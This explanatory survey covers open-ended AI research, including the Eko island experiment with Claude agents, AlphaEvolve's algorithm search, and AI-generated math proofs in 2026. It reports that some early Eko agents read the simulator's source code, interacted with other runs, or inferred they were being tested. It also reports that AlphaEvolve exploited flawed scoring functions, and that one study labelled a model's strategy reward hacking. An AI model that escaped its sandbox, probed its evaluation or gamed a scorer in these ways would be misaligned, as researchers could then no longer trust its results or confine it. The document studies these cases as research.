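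Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended until it runs out of terrain. They also count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because during training it kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to any observer who can model that dataset, though it may seem so to people, who can't hold so much in memory. Hughes and colleagues also allow that a language model could become open-ended if combined with some outside check on its ideas.

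*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but notes that it makes open-endedness subjective. The definition also requires the observer to decide in advance how to measure errors. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require such a choice, even though open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. An agent might keep adopting new strategies that an observer can learn to predict, while its performance stays the same. They propose a definition based on how much an agent must know to earn a given reward. The *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward ρ is:

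B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(θ; A) is how much information about θ the action reflects. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, keeps growing at a steady rate.

A row of eight slot machines is not open-ended in this sense. Specifying one machine out of eight takes at most three bits, so an agent can't use more information than that, however long it plays. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment resembles an endless row of switches, each changing the reward by an unknown amount. Most lower it, but about one in six raises it. The agent can always do better by finding another good switch, and it has to keep learning to find one.

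This definition captures improvement but not interest, since few people would want to watch a machine test switches forever. It also requires a reward to measure, so it can't be applied directly to novelty search in an empty world or to language-model agents given no task, as in the Eko experiment.

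## The Eko experiment: what language-model agents do when given no task

Novelty search and POET choose what to try next by rules their designers wrote. A language model has no such rule, but it has trained on a great deal of writing about how people spend their time. In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT described what language-model agents did during thirty hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. The agents climbed, built, drew pictures and invented games, and the team found that most of them were better at later tasks as a result.

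### Earlier agents that chose their own goals

People have *intrinsic motivation* when they do something for its own sake. Researchers have tried to give machines an equivalent since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on artificial curiosity. In a simple version, the agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of its error:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

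This reward sends the agent towards things it can't yet predict, but it can also keep the agent in front of a television showing static. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan therefore rewarded *learning progress*, the speed at which the agent's prediction error falls. The error on static never falls, so watching it earns no reward. *Autotelic* agents go further and set their own goals to practise. As Cloos and colleagues point out, the designers still decided what counted as progress in all of this work.

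A language model can state a goal in words. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files and told it to be curious and propose its own tasks. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and checkers for leap years and palindromes. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues think the model chose them because they are common in its training data. The agent also repeated tasks whenever it had not recorded doing them. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied on the next run, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it.

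The model chose these goals itself, but they were ordinary. However, the model was small, and its only environment was a folder of files.

### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. They called the agent Eko and ran thirteen copies separately. The island has raised platforms, two high points named the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives a text description of every object's position, size, shape and colour, but no images. It can move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. New cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough, a surprise the researchers hid for the agents to find.

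Every hour, the harness clears the model's context and resets the island, keeping only the agent's files. These include a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any notes and programs Eko writes for itself. In hour 20, for example, Eko can use a route up the Spire that it wrote down in hour 2.

The harness starts each session with the word "Begin". Opus often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly resets, agents slowed down after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. An agent left alone would probably have stopped early on the first day, so the experiment shows what these agents do when something keeps prompting them to act.

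The researchers also had to confine the agents to the simulated island. In early runs, some agents read its source code or came across other runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. In the main runs, the agents had no access to the source code, the internet or one another.

### How far the runs diverged

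All thirteen agents started with the same files on the same island. Agent 9 climbed the Spire in its second hour by standing on the rock and two cubes. It spelled its name in cubes in hour 4, used the ring as a basketball hoop in hour 10 and bowled the rock at ten cubes in hour 11. From hour 15 it mostly laid out patterns on the ground, including Orion and Cassiopeia. Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube in the sea. According to Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, Agent 2 arranged four cubes as a memorial, walked around them and stood in the middle for the rest of the session.

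Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 never set foot on a platform. It had wrongly noted that a jump lifted it only about two centimetres, and had advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. Instead, it made pictures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it read its list of past pictures and chose a subject that wasn't on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

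To compare the runs, the team watched replays and drew up a fixed list of activities in five groups: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Opus 4.7 then read the transcripts, divided them into spans of at least five minutes and labelled each span. It could also label a span as resting or as work on files. Separately, it read each agent's final memory files and marked which activities appeared in them.

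Opus was therefore labelling the behaviour of other copies of Opus, partly from their own descriptions. Some results don't depend on its judgement, because the simulator recorded every position. The recordings confirm that eight agents climbed the Spire and that agent 12 stayed on the ground, but they can't be used to determine whether four cubes are a memorial.

### Throwing while jumping

Agent 1 had thrown a cube straight up from a standing position and measured a height of 19.55 units. In hour 6 it tried throwing a cube in mid-jump, 0.20 seconds after leaving the ground, and expected a height of about 26. The cube reached 32.24. Agent 1 wrote, "There's a 6m discrepancy I don't fully understand."

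The agent first checked how high it could carry a cube by jumping, which corrected an old note but didn't account for the extra height. It then proposed that the cube kept some of the body's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown from standing, even though the agent would release it from higher up. If only release height mattered, it should go higher. The agent waited 0.35 seconds, threw while falling, and the cube reached only 16.27.

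In hour 7 it varied the delay:

| Delay after jumping | Highest point of the cube |
|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 43.95 |
| 0.18 s | 32.28 |
| 0.20 s | 30.19 |
| 0.22 s | 26.25 |
| 0.25 s | 24.39 |

It concluded that 0.10 seconds was the best delay, although it had tried nothing shorter. The agent's main explanation was right. The island's code computes the velocity of a thrown object as:

v = s · d + 6 · up + 0.35 · v_body

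Here, s is the speed the agent asks for, up to 10, d is the direction of the throw, "up" is a unit vector pointing upwards, and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body. The researchers didn't know about the last term. They had used OpenAI's Codex to write the island's code, and Codex had added it without being asked.

Six of the thirteen agents made this discovery and tested it. The underlying physics, that a ball thrown from a moving car keeps the car's speed, is in any textbook, so it was certainly in the model's training data. But the agent could not have learned from that data that this particular island worked that way. It found out by noticing a wrong prediction and choosing a test that could have proved its explanation false.

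Eko's explanations were not always this good. One agent decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic, but the island has no air resistance, and the agent's measurements weren't comparable.

### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four features that psychologists and philosophers associate with play.

Players make up *rules and challenges* they don't need. Agent 1 put eight cubes around a structure it called a cathedral, then tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Players also *repeat things with variations*. The same agent began by throwing and catching a cube, and over the next twenty hours it threw higher and added timing rules and more objects until it was juggling.

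*Make-believe* gives objects a meaning they don't normally have. Agent 10 arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand where the hour hand should be. Finally, players pursue *goals for their own sake* and without much attachment. Agent 10 recorded fifty cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that all fifty had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to rise and fall. Its program had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. The agent cancelled the record, fixed the timing and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

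A language model searched the transcripts for episodes with at least one of these features and found 495 in the thirteen Opus runs, or about 38 per run. In a separate comparison of three Claude models over ten hours, Claude Opus 5 rated the episodes without knowing which model had produced them. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the much smaller Haiku 4.5 on every feature, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

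The team tried to avoid overcounting by requiring each episode to include physical action on the island, not just talk about a game, and by telling the judge that it was fine to find nothing. But they also told it to search exhaustively, and the four features are broad. Under the first, any new goal the agent set itself could qualify. It would help to know how many episodes the same judge would find in transcripts of an agent doing an assigned job.

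Whether this behaviour counts as play depends partly on motive. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt agrees that Eko meets some of his criteria for animal play, which the team used. Other researchers told the magazine that they would need more evidence about cognition and motivation. Cloos and colleagues describe only behaviour and leave open whether Eko enjoys anything.

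### How much came from the instructions

The agents' character file described them as loving exploring and learning, and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." This description nominally sets a goal, as a restaurant owner does by telling a cook to "make the place better".

To test how much the file mattered, the team ran five more Opus agents without it and cut the main instructions to a note about the workspace and how to connect to the island. These agents took up about the same range of activities, so the file did not cause the building and climbing. However, five runs could miss a moderate difference, and the catalogue of play episodes covers only agents that had the file.

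The control also left other influences in place. The harness still prompted the agents to continue whenever they stopped. The memory files still included advice on recording techniques and on noting what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which may have encouraged experiments. Even the objects' names, such as the Spire for a tall column and Summit for the platform next to it, could easily make an agent think of climbing.

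The instructions weren't enough by themselves. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, both models from other companies, had the character file and the same harness prompts but did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. The judge found about 15 play episodes per run for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, which may account for some of the gap.

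Something about Opus 4.7 or Claude Code therefore made this behaviour more likely, but the experiment doesn't show what it was. Phillip Isola, one of the MIT researchers, told MIT Technology Review that Eko did not "suddenly magically decide to play". He pointed out that it had learned from human culture and that engineers at Anthropic had trained it. The activities fit that description, since basketball, bowling, clocks and constellations are all familiar. The agents added a way to do them with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, which is combinational creativity in Boden's terms.

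### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, each agent had one hour on a fresh island to pursue each of four goals. Thirteen new agents with empty memory files attempted the same goals. Both groups used the same underlying model, so any advantage had to come from the files.

| Goal | Experienced agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
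| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground, quickly | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar scores, all above 4 cubes |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so an agent has to know about the rock to build more. One new agent built two towers and declared the goal met. Because the harness kept it running, it began to play with the rock, noticed an extra cube and went on to build five towers.

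The team then edited the memory files of three experienced agents and gave each version five attempts at every goal. When they deleted every mention of the rock trick from agent 2's files, its number of towers fell from six to two, and its other scores didn't change. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

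Agent 7 had noted that placing cubes was unreliable and that it was better to throw them into a stack. It built significantly taller towers after this note was deleted. An agent that learns by writing notes can trust a mistake for as long as it keeps the note, as agent 12 did with its jumps.

These edits are good evidence that particular notes caused particular skills, at least in the three agents the team selected. The evidence that *play* taught the agents is weaker. The new agents had no experience of the island, so the comparison shows only that thirty hours of experience are better than none. A stronger test would include agents that had spent thirty hours on assigned exercises. Those agents might have learned more, although nobody could have assigned the mid-jump throw, because the designers didn't know it was possible.

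### How models and people choose goals

The Eko experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have spent the thirty hours differently. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a much simpler setting.

In the Eko experiment, the player chooses one of six potions and then picks two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills only if the recipe is right. Some recipes help with others. After a short practice, the player has 144 turns and can attempt any potion on each. A surprise test then covers all six recipes. The 175 human players were students who earned nothing extra for learning recipes. Each of the five models played a text version 50 times.

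The researchers measured variety with the entropy of each player's choices:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

Here pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. H is 0 if the player always attempts the same potion and about 1.79 if they attempt all six equally often. The table gives averages.

| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Entropy |
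|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People usually worked out one recipe after another and then rehearsed them in rotation. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and made that potion for the rest of the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion on the list in every run, and in most runs it never got the recipe right. Gemini came closest to the human pattern, closer even than Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. Each model's 50 runs also tended to resemble one another more than the human players did.

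Asking the models to reason step by step made only some of them explore more. Gemini's entropy rose to 1.70, but GPT-5's fell to 0.04 because it found a recipe sooner and kept using it. Telling the models to act like students in a psychology study made little difference. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original version on a website and still chose the same potion 84% of the time.

Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's strategy as reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. That seems harsh, since nobody had told the models to learn all six recipes, and repeating a recipe that works is sensible if the aim is to fill flasks. Nobody had told the students to learn all the recipes either, but most of them tried. The result matters for OMNI and similar systems, which assume that a language model shares people's sense of what is interesting.

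The results from the potion game and the island seem to conflict on whether models vary their goals. Opus 4.7 is newer and stronger than the models in the game, which may explain part of the difference. But Sonnet 4.5, which chose one potion over and over in the game, showed all four signatures of play when Cloos and colleagues ran it on the island for ten hours, though less strongly than Opus. In the game, it had to answer with a number from a menu, and each full flask marked one choice as a success. On the island, it could write out its thoughts before acting, and no activity counted as winning.

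## AlphaEvolve: searching for new algorithms with an automatic score

The agents on the island had no set task, so it was hard to judge how well they had done. With AlphaEvolve, by contrast, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, a person writes a program that scores any proposed solution, and the system searches for solutions that score higher. It has beaten several long-standing mathematical records this way. The scores leave little doubt that these solutions are good, so the interesting questions are how new they are and how much of the novelty came from the system.

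### FunSearch and the cap set problem

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Google DeepMind (2023) described FunSearch's results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with a language model.

The best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are defined on a grid with three positions in each of n dimensions. Three points form a line if, in every dimension, their positions are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line. The largest cap set has four of the grid's nine points in two dimensions, and 20 of its 81 points in four dimensions. Nobody knows how large a cap set can be in eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points. The largest known had 496 points until FunSearch found one with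 512.

FunSearch prompted the model to write a short Python function that gives each point a priority, rather than a list of points. A fixed, human-written program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The size of the finished set was the function's score. FunSearch gave the model some of its best functions so far, prompted it for a new one, and repeated this millions of times.

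Searching for programs that construct mathematical objects has an advantage over searching for the objects directly, because many of the best objects are highly regular and can be described in a few lines of code. Most mediocre objects have no short description, so a search over short programs leaves most of them out.

### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch could change one function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code in any language, and it needs thousands of samples from a model instead of millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the scoring function. The starting program can be very crude. The system then repeats five steps:

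1. It picks a program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model proposes edits to the chosen program.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It adds the program and its score to the database.

The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce fewer but better ones. To save time, the system can try each program on easy tests first and drop it if it fails.

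If the database kept only the highest scorers, the search could get stuck like a maze robot in a dead end. AlphaEvolve therefore also keeps varied programs, as the archive in novelty search does. It combines two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each type and one that divides the programs into separate populations that develop mostly on their own.

Google used an early version to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. The resulting rule is very short. If c is the job's share of a machine's free processing power and m is its share of the free memory, the machine's score is:

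score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job would take a fifth of the processing power and a fifth of the memory on machine A, but half the processing power and a tenth of the memory on machine B. A scores −2.4 and B scores −5.8, so the job goes to A. The last two terms penalise imbalance. Placing the job on B would leave that machine with plenty of memory but too little processing power to use it. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Another AlphaEvolve result cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

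### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, set out his products:

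- m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Adding and subtracting these products gives every entry of the answer. For example, m₁ + m₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top right entry.

In Strassen's products, the a's always come before the b's. The method therefore still works when the entries are matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. To multiply 4 × 4 matrices, we can cut each one into four 2 × 2 blocks and treat the blocks as entries. This takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of 49. The usual method takes 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of real or complex numbers.

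*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the website MaplePrimes, points out that methods from decades earlier match or beat AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications. A 1968 method by Winograd takes 48 and a 1970 method by Waksman takes 46. But these methods change the order of the factors, so they work for numbers but not for blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works for blocks too, so it can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For instance, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks five times in a row. Strassen's method takes 49⁵ multiplications, or about 282 million, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48⁵, or about 255 million.

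The number of multiplications for n × n matrices therefore grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Theorists already had methods with much lower exponents. In November 2026, OpenAI released a partly computer-checked proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The practical benefit of AlphaEvolve's method is also doubtful. According to the MaplePrimes post, it uses 1,264 additions, compared with 318 in Strassen's, before any attempt to simplify either. The post also notes that the ordinary method is usually fastest on real computers because it uses memory more efficiently.

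AlphaEvolve improved a program that then found the 48 products. The researchers gave it a standard optimisation program, which starts with random coefficients for a fixed number of products and adjusts them to reduce the error. A version of this program scored well if it found solutions with few products from many random starts. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve made the program add random noise, penalise large coefficients and pull coefficients towards whole and half numbers. Machine-learning engineers would recognise most of these tricks, so this looks like combinational creativity in Boden's terms, although the combination produced something that people had sought for 56 years.

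The researchers also helped guide the search. They asked the model for solutions close to whole or half numbers, and the code that AlphaEvolve edited already used complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues later converted AlphaEvolve's solution into one that uses only fractions and whole numbers, which showed that complex numbers weren't necessary. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48.

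*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, matched the best known result for 38 of them and improved it for 14. For 4 × 4 matrices, the record is still 48 multiplications, according to the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists doing it in 47 as an unsolved problem. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

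### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find an object with the best possible value of some quantity. It matched the best known object on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The improvements were often small. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, when the previous record was 592.

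Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended this work to 67 problems, some of them already solved, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve found the best known solution in most cases and a better one in several, but on some problems it didn't match the best published solution. A match is weak evidence of novelty, because the published solution may have been in the model's training data. It isn't necessarily a failure, though, since some of the known solutions can't be improved.

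One of the improvements concerned *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible in a grid that has p points along each side and wraps round at the edges, where p is a prime number. For three dimensions and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a general recipe for a set with at most this many points:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

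For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The first two terms were already known, so AlphaEvolve improved only the remainder. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved that the recipe works, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer can check.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was very similar to a published one. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper describing the published set, but they don't rule out that the paper was in Gemini's training data.

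Hints made a large difference. In a related problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small *Nikodym sets* in a two-dimensional grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points, which is about 11 times fewer when q = 10,201 (ignoring constant factors). When the team told it that q^(3/2) was possible, but not how, it found several constructions that left out that many. On an unsolved problem, researchers can't be certain that such a hint is true.

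Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. They concluded that it excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

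### When the search exploits the scoring function

AlphaEvolve keeps any solution that scores well, even if it does so only because of a mistake in the scoring function. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In their conclusions, they describe how it happened but not how often.

A common cause was a scoring function that checked a condition at a limited number of points. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere else. The search can find such a function without any intention to deceive, because it tries many programs and the scorer doesn't distinguish this one from a valid solution. Some experiments also used a cheap language model as part of the scoring, and AlphaEvolve found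 ways to exploit its errors.

A high score can also be due to chance. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used several search methods to find procedures for getting a small model to answer competition mathematics questions. For each method, the team took the procedure that did best on the 2024 exam and tested it on the 2025 exam. Accuracy fell by more than 10%, compared with about 5% for asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The 2025 exam was probably harder, but the searches had also picked procedures that had been lucky on the 2024 exam, as their scores dropped when the team repeated that test ten times.

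A stricter scorer prevents many of these errors. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded every coefficient and checked that the result was exactly right. They tested the data-centre rule on workloads the search had not used. When the search edited the low-level code that runs a large AI model, the automatic check used random inputs, so human experts then confirmed that the code was correct for every input.

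### Where the novelty comes from

Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve to see what each contributed. In one version, the model always received the same starting program, so it couldn't build on earlier results. In another, it received no background on the problem. Both versions did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem. On matrix multiplication, using only one small model also worsened the results.

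None of these versions removed the language model altogether. Older evolutionary systems made random changes or followed handwritten rules instead of using one, but Novikov and colleagues did not test AlphaEvolve against such a system. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model could beat the published record on one fairly easy problem for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

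Gideoni and colleagues questioned how much the evolution adds. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and compared it with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. *Independent sampling* asks a model for a program many times and keeps the best one. *Sequential sampling* shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and asks for more. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out. The table shows five of the problems.

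| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
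| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The comparison with AlphaEvolve isn't fair, because AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice. The team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

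These results are more compatible with those of Novikov and colleagues than they seem. Sequential sampling also lets the model build on earlier programs, so its success suggests that building on them matters more than selecting them carefully. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the touching spheres problem fits their finding that evolution helps there, though money and advice may explain some of the lead.

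The way people stated the problem made a bigger difference. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other three methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints but in only one of three with minimal hints.

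### The person still chooses the objective

Other teams have built open-source systems that work like AlphaEvolve. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This is good evidence that the general method works outside Google, but weaker evidence about novelty, because later teams know from AlphaEvolve's results which records can be beaten.

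Google now sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. They have to supply working code and, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, specify how to measure its performance. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers used it to speed up calculations on encrypted data. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (November 2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of agents with computer-checked proofs to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

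In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a scoring function that defines what counts as better, and the system looks for ways to raise the score. It can freely choose subgoals, invent search methods and rewrite some of its own instructions, but it can't change the scoring function. A mathematician who noticed that the uncertainty inequality was easier to attack in another form could switch to that form, but AlphaEvolve would keep searching the original one.

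Stating the objective can take more work than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who spent many months working out how to express what they wanted. They often discovered a requirement only when AlphaEvolve produced a solution that violated it. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but they knew the system well and their problems were already precisely defined.

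## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

AlphaEvolve needs a person to write a scoring function. Most famous open problems in mathematics instead require a proof that a statement is true or false, and partial proofs are hard to score. In 2026, language models began to produce complete proofs, at first a few at a time and later hundreds at a time.

### Why an open problem is a strong test

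A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, because no solution existed. With most other tests, including OMEGA, a critic can suspect that the training data contained something very close to the answer. Mathematicians can also check a proof, often by computer, so its correctness isn't a matter of taste.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which a website now tracks. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools helped to reclassify about 100 of them as solved within months, mostly by finding relevant work in the literature. In many other cases, a model combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human help.

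The organisers of a test called First Proof avoided this problem by writing questions that had never appeared in the literature or online, Nature reported. But nobody had spent decades trying to answer those questions, so a famous problem is a better test of difficulty. Experts would also probably have noticed if a solution to a famous problem had already been published.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

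Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. It checks whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A Lean certificate is a proof that passes this check. The check works just as well when the proof is millions of lines long and unreadable.

The certificate doesn't show that the statement in the file is the one mathematicians care about. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A carelessly written statement could therefore be much easier to prove than the original, just as a careless scoring function let AlphaEvolve cheat. Experts have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the statement of one result about the Riemann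 zeta function takes nine lines and uses Lean's standard library definition of the function, which leaves little room for this kind of loophole.

The mathematician Daniel Litt expects models to become good at checking definitions too. But in *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he also points to cases where the formal proof differs from the accompanying English text. The theorem is still true in these cases, but a reader may learn an argument that doesn't work.

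### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the collection contained 722 papers in 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced a result on about 9% of the problems.

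OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and reported solutions to special cases of another 27%. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the release four days later, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

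The results were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This cost estimate is in line with OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which the tokens for ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total. If a failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one, counting failures makes each October result about 11 times more expensive, which is still cheap for a problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

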